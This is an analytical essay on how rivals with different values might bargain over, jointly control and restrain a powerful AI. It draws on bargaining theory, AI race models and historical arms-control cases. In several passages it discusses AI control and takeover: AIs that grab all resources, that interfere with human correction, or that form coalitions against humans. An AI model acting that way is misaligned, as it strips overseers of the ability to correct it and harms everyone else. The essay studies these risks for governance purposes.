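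The author gives several reasons. Dictators do many of their worst things, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, to stay in power, and someone who already had everything would no longer need to. Competition for high office selects more for competence than for cruelty. Even bad rulers have friends and people they love, and would probably want a world of flourishing people. They would also be unlikely to cause vast suffering by accident. Minds designed purely to serve a ruler's purposes might have no capacity to suffer, just as the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat with no mind. A ruler who hated someone might torture that person forever, but would have little reason to make trillions of copies of them to torture.

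Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that many people enjoy terrorising others, so the victims' suffering would be the goal and not a side effect. The commenter added that a religious zealot might want hell to exist as part of a just world, and keep wanting it after losing faith in God. This commenter thought that giving Putin control of a superintelligence would be worse than extinction. They also wrote that a purely selfish ruler might save nearly all the resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small group of people to dominate, with no vast happy civilisation to outweigh their misery. The author answered that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos.

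Neither side had data, but the author claimed at least 90% confidence in Putin's case. One reader, commenting on a reply posted in May, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are free of all pressure. Even 90% confidence might not be enough. If a ruler has a 90% chance of creating a good future, worth 1, and a 10% chance of creating a terrible one, worth −*h*, the gamble is better than an empty universe only if *h* is less than 9. Someone who thinks the terrible future is 100 times as bad as the good one is good should refuse the gamble.

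Fear of a rival's values also affects how people behave during a race to build AI. The post criticises people who would rather rush to build an American AI than slow down and risk a Chinese one aligned with Xi Jinping. Suppose two careful rivals each have an even chance of winning. One of them could skip its safety work, which would give it a 60% chance of winning, leave its rival with 20%, and create a 20% chance of catastrophe. Skipping the work raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.6 if it thinks its rival's victory would be worth nothing, but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.7 if it thinks that victory would be worth half as much as its own. So believing that value is fragile can make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is false.

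### Which premises could a joint project make false?

The argument for near-identical values holds only if the AI pursues a fixed goal without limit and no one can correct or resist it. A project has some control over each of these conditions.

It could give the AI a satiable goal, one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost fully, leaving the rest for other people's purposes, as with the party in the earlier example that needed only 1%. Carlsmith asks why builders couldn't give an AI satiable values too, if such values would make people safe for one another. But an AI that gets 99% of what it wants from one galaxy still has a reason to take all the others for the last 1%, unless it would lose something by trying. Satiable goals also don't help if the little the AI wants is something another member can't tolerate.

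A second possibility is to limit what the AI may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an AI leaves every attribute outside its goal unchanged, any improvement as measured by its goal can be a real improvement. But this limit can be too strict to be useful. In the recommender example, all the resources are already in use, so a system that isn't allowed to change diversity or well-being can't improve anything. It is also hard to protect things nobody has thought to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that a milder limit, which keeps the AI's behaviour close to a harmless starting point, can produce better results than doing nothing, even when the goal contains little information. The builders would have to find the right strength for the limit, and with any limit they may lose some of what a more capable AI could achieve.

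The project could also let people correct the goal over time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people who revise the goal at regular intervals can start with whatever they most need more of and stop when there is nothing more to gain. The recommender's designers would begin with revenue and quality, as before, but step in when all four attributes reached 5. For this to work, the AI must not waste the resources it takes from other things, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their corrections. If there is no limit to how much it might waste, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

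Being able to correct an AI's goal later reduces the need to write down everyone's values in advance, but it gives power to whoever makes the corrections. If one member of a project can change the goal alone, the others have to trust that member's values almost as much as they would otherwise have had to trust the AI's. A project whose members have different values therefore has reason to require several of them to agree to any change, and to let any one of them call a halt.

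This is close to Carlsmith's conclusion. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute power, so what each person would do with it is never tested. He warns that having many powerful agents isn't enough, because a world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks would have no place for humans who had nothing to trade and no means of defence. Each member of a society would need enough power to protect what it cares about.

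One reader of his essay objected that population growth also adds people who don't share our values, and that it doesn't seem to make us worse off. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every difference in values is a threat. But those people are roughly equal in strength and trade under common laws, and the reader accepted that AIs could be dangerous if they formed a coalition against humans.

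A project's design choices apply only to its own AI. If an outsider builds an unlimited AI with a fixed goal, the members' restraint won't protect them. The members might want their AI to be powerful enough to stop that, but the more power they give it, the more they depend on its limits and their shared control of it.

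## Can people with different values agree by bargaining on what one AI should do?

Parties that control one AI but want different things have to agree on what it should do. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, expects disagreements to remain even if the parties look for an ethical principle they all accept. He thinks asking whose values a shared AI ought to serve is pointless unless each party finds sharing attractive, because otherwise they will build rival systems instead of a shared one. He therefore treats the AI's goal as something to negotiate, like the terms of a contract.

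### Plans that waste nothing

A plan for the AI wastes something if another plan would make one party better off and nobody worse off. Economists call a plan without such waste Pareto-optimal. The mathematics of these plans goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, who considered an impartial planner choosing for a group. As Mongin (1994) states the result, suppose that the planner and all the members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

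*u* = *a₁u₁* + *a₂u₂* + … + *b*.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this to an AI with two owners who have the same beliefs. Any Pareto-optimal plan for the AI maximises *w₁*E[*u₁*] + *w₂*E[*u₂*], where E[*u*] is expected utility and the weights *w₁* and *w₂* add up to 1. To see why, we can plot each plan as a point, with one owner's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. By choosing between two plans at random, the AI can reach any point on the line between them, so the set of possible points has no dents. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the outer edge of this set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

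In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that has to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot gives their values equal weight, cutting the cake in half scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, while giving it all to one of them scores 15. The robot cuts the cake in half as long as Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds. Above two thirds, she gets the whole cake.

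Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, as Critch notes, though no rival would agree to it. The owners also can't always get the division they want by choosing weights. For example, the two parties from earlier sections, A and B, have linear values and must divide all of humanity's future resources. If their weights are equal, every division scores the same, and if A's weight is even slightly larger, the AI gives A everything. No weights single out a 60–40 split, so the parties would have to specify it another way. Critch suggests adjusting their utility functions very slightly, so that the outer edge of the set of achievable utilities curves.

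Comparing utilities is also a problem. Doubling B's utility numbers and halving B's weight relative to A's leaves the AI's behaviour unchanged, so a weight means nothing until the parties have agreed on a scale. Harsanyi used his theorem to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the objection that the numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection to Harsanyi's argument.

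People who only want a deal can ignore that dispute, but they may still care about fairness. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that a friendly AI's utility function should contain no separate term for equality, because the intuition for one is less trustworthy than the theorem's assumptions. That won't reassure B, since an AI that gives linear parties equal weight is indifferent between splitting everything evenly and giving it all to A.

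### How to divide the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing one outcome. As Kibris (2008) describes it, the rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

Suppose again that A and B each expect 0.3 from a race that has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If A's share of the resources is *x*, the rule maximises (*x* − 0.3)(1 − *x* − 0.3), which is largest at *x* = 0.5, an equal split. If A's chance of winning is instead 0.4 and B's is 0.2, the product becomes (*x* − 0.4)(0.8 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.6, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. In both cases, avoiding the catastrophe creates an extra 0.4, and each party gets its no-deal value plus half of that extra.

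Nash showed that maximizing the product is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. It never picks an option when another would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Doubling one party's utility numbers doesn't change its choice, and neither does removing an option it would not have picked. Because the scale of the numbers makes no difference, nobody has to compare A's utility with B's.

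Other reasonable conditions lead to a different division. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. Suppose B's utility rises steadily until it has half the resources and then stops, while A's rises steadily until it has all of them. If each still expects a utility of 0.3 from the race, Nash's rule gives A 57.5% of the resources, and the other rule gives A about 64%. So parties who both want a deal may still disagree about which rule is fair.

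Nash's rule gives more to the party that would do better without a deal. If A and B have linear values and no-deal values *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ, A's share is (1 + *d*ᴬ − *d*ᴮ)/2. A can therefore get a larger share by improving its own position in the race, and damaging B's position by the same amount works just as well. This gives both parties a reason to keep racing while they negotiate.

The parties also have a reason to bluff. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate what it could get on its own to win a higher priority. If A really expects 0.3 but convinces B that it expects 0.5, A gets 0.6 of the resources. If both insist that they expect 0.6, no division can satisfy both, and they may end up racing even though each would have been happy with half.

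### Betting on who is right

When the parties to a bargain have different beliefs, they may both prefer a bet to an equal split. Suppose A is 90% sure that a new safety method will work by 2030, and B is 90% sure that it won't. Each values getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. If they divide everything equally, each gets 0.5. If they agree that the AI will serve whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so both prefer the bet.

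Critch and Russell's cake example works the same way. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting it. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

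A bet might even allow a deal that would otherwise be impossible. In an earlier example, A and B each believed they had a 60% chance of winning the race, so no division could satisfy both. A bet that each values at 0.9 would satisfy them, but they would need to find an event that they disagree about this strongly and that both can observe.

The AI that Critch and Russell describe settles such bets automatically. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to it. It also uses each party's own beliefs to judge which actions would serve that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Alice's weight is then above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If she had been only 60% sure of red, and Bob 60% sure of green, the AI would still have cut the cake in half. Splitting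 it would have been better for both, because a bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them.

But small disagreements can add up. If ten events happen, and A had given each a 60% probability while B had given each 40%, A's weight ends up about 58 times B's. A party could lose nearly all its influence over the AI because it was a slightly worse forecaster, which has nothing to do with how much weight its values deserve.

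The gains from betting also exist only in the parties' expectations. A and B together expect 1.8 from resources worth 1 in total, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. Someone who thinks the safety method has a 50% chance of working would expect each party to get 0.5, the same as from an equal split. The same person would value the cake bet at 15 each, which is less than the 20 from half a cake. Critch and Russell assume the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob may have evidence that Alice hasn't seen, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for that evidence. After sharing their evidence, they may no longer want to bet.

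### Would the loser keep the deal?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small AI of this kind and had it settle a bet between its two owners. The AI moved around a simulated frozen lake with two goals. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of moves would slip.

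The researchers first put the AI in a world where moves never slipped. It headed for goal 2 until eight moves in a row had succeeded, then turned towards goal 1. The owner of goal 2 would have given such a run only a 17% chance. In a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The owner of goal 1 had thought this impossible, so they lost all influence at once.

Desai and colleagues also worried that a losing party might be tempted to end the cooperation, so they ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the losing owner would expect at each step. The owner of goal 2 remained hopeful until the AI turned away, and then expected much less. Neither owner could quit, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise, but not whether real governments or companies would give in to it.

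Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled. If A and B bet everything, the loser gets nothing from the deal, so a loser that could still expect 0.3 from a race would be better off racing.

They could instead agree that the winner gets 70% of the resources and the loser 30%. Before the bet, each would expect 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is less than 0.9 but more than the 0.5 from an equal split. The loser would have nothing to gain by leaving, as long as its chances in a race hadn't improved since the bet. If the AI had become too powerful for anyone to resist, the loser would have to accept the result. A party that foresaw this might insist on a smaller bet.

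### Moral trade

People with the same beliefs can also gain from a deal if they care about different things. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade in a 2015 article of that name. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks makes the world better. This is possible when something matters a lot to one party and little to the other.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill apply the idea to a future with superintelligent AI. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it would cost little, a minority that does care could pay the majority to treat digital minds well. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill describes environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the environmentalists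 control the Earth and the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, both can get most of what they want.

Such groups may also differ in when they want resources and how much risk they will accept. Some may want resources soon, for people alive today, while others don't mind waiting. It may be impossible to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so groups that tolerate risk could trade safer galaxies for uncertain ones. But Forethought expects disagreement about the future, a common reason for trade, to become a weaker one. If everyone has superintelligent advisers, investors may disagree less, so they would gain less from betting.

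Groups can trade only if they have something to offer. If a few people hold all the power, everyone else's views may go unrepresented. Animals and future people get nothing from trade unless somebody with resources cares about them. Majority rule can also block trades, because a majority may ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to laws against psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might see as a ban on some of the best things money can buy.

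Trade helps less when many groups have linear values, so what each group can achieve then depends largely on what it owns before trading. Forethought guesses, without data, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of the people competing for as many resources as they can get. MacAskill thinks trade between groups is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future, but his best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will have only 5–10% of the value it could have had.

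### How threats can destroy the gains

In Nash's formula, A gains as much from lowering B's no-deal outcome as from raising its own by the same amount. Suppose A can commit to an action that would leave B with −0.3 if they fail to agree, without reducing its own payoff. A's share rises from 0.5 to (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.8. B should accept the remaining 0.2, even though it would have expected 0.3 from a race without A's threat. If B makes the same threat against A, they return to an equal split. But if the talks then fail, each ends up with −0.3 instead of 0.3.

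Forethought worries that even a few carried-out threats could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose that trade lets a group reach 90% of the best future it can imagine, but people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If those resources do a hundred times as much harm as they could have done good, the total is 0.9 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.1, which the group would consider worse than an empty universe. This problem is greatest for people who think that suffering matters more than happiness, or who live in a world where terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than equally good ones.

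Threats can do damage even when nobody carries them out. Forethought points out that people with better values may be less willing to threaten others, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are willing. A law against threats would help, but groups that profit from threats have no reason to support it.

A project could agree to ignore threats when it works out what each party would get without a deal. It would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary competition, since a company also harms its rivals by building its own AI. One test is whether a party would do the harmful thing even if the other party had nothing to offer in return. A company that wants to win a race would still build its AI, while a blackmailer would have no reason to act. However, the test doesn't exclude people who want others to suffer for its own sake, because they would also act without the prospect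 of a deal.

### When a small group wants others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg's objection to CEV, which Yudkowsky accepted, is about such people. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) considers a version in which an imaginary parliament decides what the AI will do. Each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates must negotiate as if a random draw will settle the vote, although it won't. Without that rule, Cederborg notes, even a narrow majority could do whatever it wanted to everyone else.

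If people don't reach a deal, the rule makes a randomly chosen person dictator. In the example from the first section, 1% of people would impose something worth −100 on everyone else, while any other dictator would provide a good future worth 1. An ordinary person would therefore expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 without a deal, so the 1% could demand all the resources. Even if only 0.1% of people were like this, everyone else would expect 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 without a deal, and would still give up about a tenth of the good future to be safe.

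Cederborg's own example is worse because his fanatics want to punish heretics and have little interest in resources. They would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment for the heretics in place of a small chance of the greatest possible one. If ordinary people valued the greatest punishment at −10,000, they would expect about −99 without a deal, and their delegates would vote for a guaranteed outcome almost that bad. There is no limit to how bad an outcome the delegates might accept, because a clever AI can always devise a worse punishment.

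A commenter on Cederborg's post observed that the same thing can happen when five people share a cake and one of them is a sadist. By the same arithmetic, the other four would give up everything if the sadist's rule would harm them more than four times as much as anyone else's rule would benefit them.

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. How much the objection matters in practice depends partly on how common such preferences are.

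It is mainly an objection to starting from a random dictator. In a real negotiation, a group of 1% of people who have no AI project of their own and can't block anyone else's would have little influence, but the random-dictator rule gives them a lot. Suppose instead that nobody builds the AI if there is no deal, and that this outcome is worth 0 to everyone. Ordinary people could then refuse any deal that left them worse off, but any one person could also block the whole project.

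Cederborg proposes a different solution, in which the AI would ignore a preference about a particular person, say Steve, unless it came from concern for Steve's well-being or Steve agreed that the AI should consider it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to see Steve punished, so they would have nothing to bargain with. The rule would also exclude some wishes that many people think are reasonable. For example, the AI would ignore a wish to see a murderer imprisoned to protect other people, unless the murderer agreed, because the wish is about him and doesn't come from concern for his well-being. The project would also have to decide which preferences are about Steve. A believer who wants nobody anywhere to blaspheme might say that this preference is about God rather than Steve.

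### Keeping the agreement: trade or merge

A bargain that everyone prefers can still fail because nobody trusts the others to keep it. Suppose A and B each promise to give up their own AI projects and divide the benefits of a joint one equally. If A secretly continues its own project, it might have an 80% chance of winning everything, which is better for A than half. B knows this, so unless it can check what A is doing, it has reason to continue its own project as well, and the two end up racing again.

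In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two ways for AIs to cooperate. He first considered two companies. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information that the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the managers of the new company may serve themselves instead of its owners.

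Dai thought that AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they own and know. They would only need to check the new AI once, while building it. He thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI was running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

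His merged AI would also average the original AIs' beliefs. In the cake example, it would consider red and green equally likely and cut the cake in half, giving Alice and Bob 20 each, while Critch and Russell's AI would make a bet that gave each of them an expected 27. But with his AI, nobody would lose a bet and then want to leave.

People can't merge in this way, but they come close if they build one AI to serve them all and give up their separate projects. They would still have to check that the new AI pursues the agreed goal, which is difficult with present methods, and that no one has kept a second AI in reserve. Unlike Dai's AIs, the people would still exist afterwards, with their own interests and perhaps some control over the system. Critch and Russell leave that situation to future work.

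Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party could check that each had done so. He noticed that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. Two rival superpowers could face a similar problem, since each might suspect that any inspector strong enough to supervise them both would favour its rival.

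Merging also makes mistakes harder to correct. If A and B keep separate AIs and trade, each can still defend itself when the other breaks a promise, but neither can defend itself if they hand everything to one AI and its goal turns out to be wrong. They could reduce the danger by merging in stages. For example, each could transfer a tenth of its computer chips to the joint project at a time, and stop if the other fails to match it. Neither would then gain much by cheating at any one stage, unless a small lead in computing power was enough to win the race.

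## Have rivals with different values managed to build or restrain technology together?

Rivals who share control of an AI programme are tempted to keep a secret programme in reserve, and the temptation depends on how much each would mind the other winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a model of an AI race around this quantity, called enmity.

### A race in which safety costs speed

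In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and thinks it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

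Enmity in this sense doesn't require hatred. A and B, who had to divide humanity's resources in earlier sections, have an enmity of 1 because each cares only about its own share and the loser gets nothing. The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

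*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. For *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
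| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and here extra teams increase it. Information also increases the risk because teams can use it to see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

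In this model, two teams with almost the same values may still need an agreement. If each team knows only its own capability, the formula gives a risk of about a third even when enmity is close to zero. The teams' scores are then so close that a team that became slightly more careful would lose the race to a weaker and even less careful rival.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. The teams in their model can't make binding promises, so it describes what happens without a deal. Their warning about information applies to knowledge of each team's capabilities, not to inspections that check whether everyone keeps to an agreed level of safety. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can make agreements harder to reach.

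### Five attempts at cooperation

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and send inspectors wherever it needed to. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and wanted to keep its veto. Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but each thought the other's order of steps would leave it exposed. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

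The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided a quarrel over inspections by leaving them out. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and neither superpower seemed to need such weapons when it had nuclear ones. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Countries later spent six years negotiating inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss violations while putting commercial and defence secrets at risk.

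Rivals have done better at building technology together. Twelve European states, including communist Yugoslavia, founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954 because none could afford large particle accelerators alone. They competed over where to put it and bargained over who would pay. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so members had little to hide and could see what they were paying for. CERN also worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, but it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

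American and Russian crews kept flying together on the International Space Station after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had joined the project in 1993, when it needed money and the United States wanted Russian experience and a way to stop Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. The partners argued over costs and delays, but they could tell when a module was late without inspections. Each partner kept control of its own modules, and the two sides depended on each other because the Russian part kept the station in orbit and the American part supplied much of the power.

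The United States and a group of mainly Western countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites. All the members wanted cheap international calls and broadcasts, but they disagreed about control because an American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held about 61% of it. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied ownership to use and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. Members could check the accounts and the traffic on the network. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik. Intelsat worked well for decades and became a private company in 2001.

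### Values, interests, trust or verification?

Similar values don't explain these outcomes well. American and Russian leaders differed about democracy, war and the borders of Europe, yet they kept a space station running together. The Intelsat members had more in common and still fought for years over votes and contracts. Values may have affected who joined, since the Soviet bloc stayed out of Intelsat, but the bloc also had an obvious interest in avoiding a network managed by an American company.

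Interests explain more than values do. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb within a few years, so it was better off with no deal than with a plan under which only the United States would know how to build one. Russia had no comparable alternative to cooperation in space in 1993. Interests alone don't explain the Biological Weapons Convention, though. Both superpowers would have been safer if neither had such weapons, but the Soviet Union could get that safety from American restraint while keeping a programme of its own.

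Trust and verification are hard to separate, because people need less trust when they can see what their partners are doing. Partners in a space station can see whether a module has arrived, but a promise not to grow anthrax is much harder to check, since the same equipment can make vaccines. Requiring verification can also make an agreement harder to reach. The Soviet Union refused Baruch's plan partly because it required inspections, and the biological treaty was easy to sign partly because it required none.

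Five famous cases can't settle which of these factors matters most. All three successes were projects to build something, and both failures were attempts to restrain weapons, so the two groups differ in several ways at once. In the successes, the work was visible, the military stakes were lower, and members who cheated would have gained little. The pattern also depends on which cases are chosen. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty and let each other's inspectors watch, though the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

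The space station shows that parties with very different political values can build something complicated together. It doesn't show how often they would succeed, or whether they could do it with AI. The partners only had to agree on how to run a laboratory in orbit, not on what the world's future should look like. A joint AI project would also need the kind of restraint that failed in 1946 and after 1972, because its members would have to prove that they weren't secretly building another AI elsewhere.

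### Where rivals might cooperate on AI

Some apparent conflicts of value between countries may be misunderstandings. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues looked at Europe and North America's relations with East Asia. They argue that misunderstanding undermines trust more than people usually suppose, and that real disagreement undermines it less. One of their examples is China's social credit system, which many Western accounts describe as a single score that the state gives every citizen, although it was a patchwork of separate schemes. They recommend translating more documents and exchanging researchers. They think countries that still disagree can cooperate in some areas, or agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

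They support their argument with examples and don't measure how much mistrust comes from each source. They also wrote before the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Better translation wouldn't end that dispute, because both governments understand that the chips are valuable.

Safety research can also give a rival something useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks of working with a rival. Joint work might make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Testing whether an AI can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon is an awkward place to start, since the testers may need to share facts about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think shared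 protocols and methods of verification suit cooperation better. Verification could include confirming what a data centre is doing without revealing the AI inside it. That would help with the problem that defeated the earlier weapons agreements, but even if a method worked in a laboratory, governments would still have to let someone use it.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes a single international organisation with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits fairly. In the race model, this would reduce the number of teams to one, and that team would have no reason to hurry. But the proposal explicitly leaves aside whether governments could be persuaded to accept the ban. Members would also have to agree on what a fair share is, which raises the bargaining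 problems discussed in the previous section.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested Intelsat as a model in 2025. They argued that advanced AI would have mostly commercial uses, unlike the work of the Manhattan Project or CERN. Intelsat shows that a country in the lead can accept partners and still do well. It is a weaker model for cooperation between rivals, since the Soviet Union responded by building its own network, which did little harm. If a rival responded to a joint AI project in the same way, the race would restart.

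### Is the question of whose values moot for now?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments should put off the question of whose values an AI would serve. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they call the question moot, repeating Yudkowsky's 2004 argument that the builders' intentions make no difference until someone solves alignment. They expect any superintelligence built now to kill everyone, and call it "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They think governments could agree on an international ban without settling anything else, since almost everyone wants to survive.

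Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is dangerous to ask too early what a superintelligence should do, because governments that believe the first to build one will decide what it does will treat it as a prize and race for it. They therefore advise leaders to separate the decision about whether to build one from the question of what to do with it, and not to combine the cause of survival with any other. If humanity ever learns to aim a superintelligence, they would recommend aiming it at the coherent extrapolated volition of all living humans. They don't claim that this is ideal, but they think many parties could agree on it because including everyone is the obvious default.

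In the race model, their argument depends on *s* staying near zero however careful the teams are. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to a team than losing to a rival, so if *s* is near zero, winning is worth almost nothing however much the teams dislike each other, and they have no reason to race. If a government thinks that careful work could bring *s* to 0.5, enmity matters again, and so does whose values the AI will have. The dispute is therefore mainly about a factual question, whether anyone can control a superintelligence with present methods. A government that is unsure may still want to know what it would get from a joint project before it gives up its own.

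Agreeing that a catastrophe would be bad is also not enough to prevent it. No government wanted a plague on its own territory, yet the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the largest secret bioweapons programme. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would also have to detect cheating.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

Leading AI companies promised some restraint in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. According to an ANI report that month, Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments let outsiders see how carefully each company works but don't limit how fast it develops AI.

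Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Under both the accord and the evaluator pledges, each company need only monitor its own work and let outsiders examine it. Rivals can accept these terms for quite different reasons, without agreeing on what AI should ultimately do.

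At about the same time, US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round was set for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

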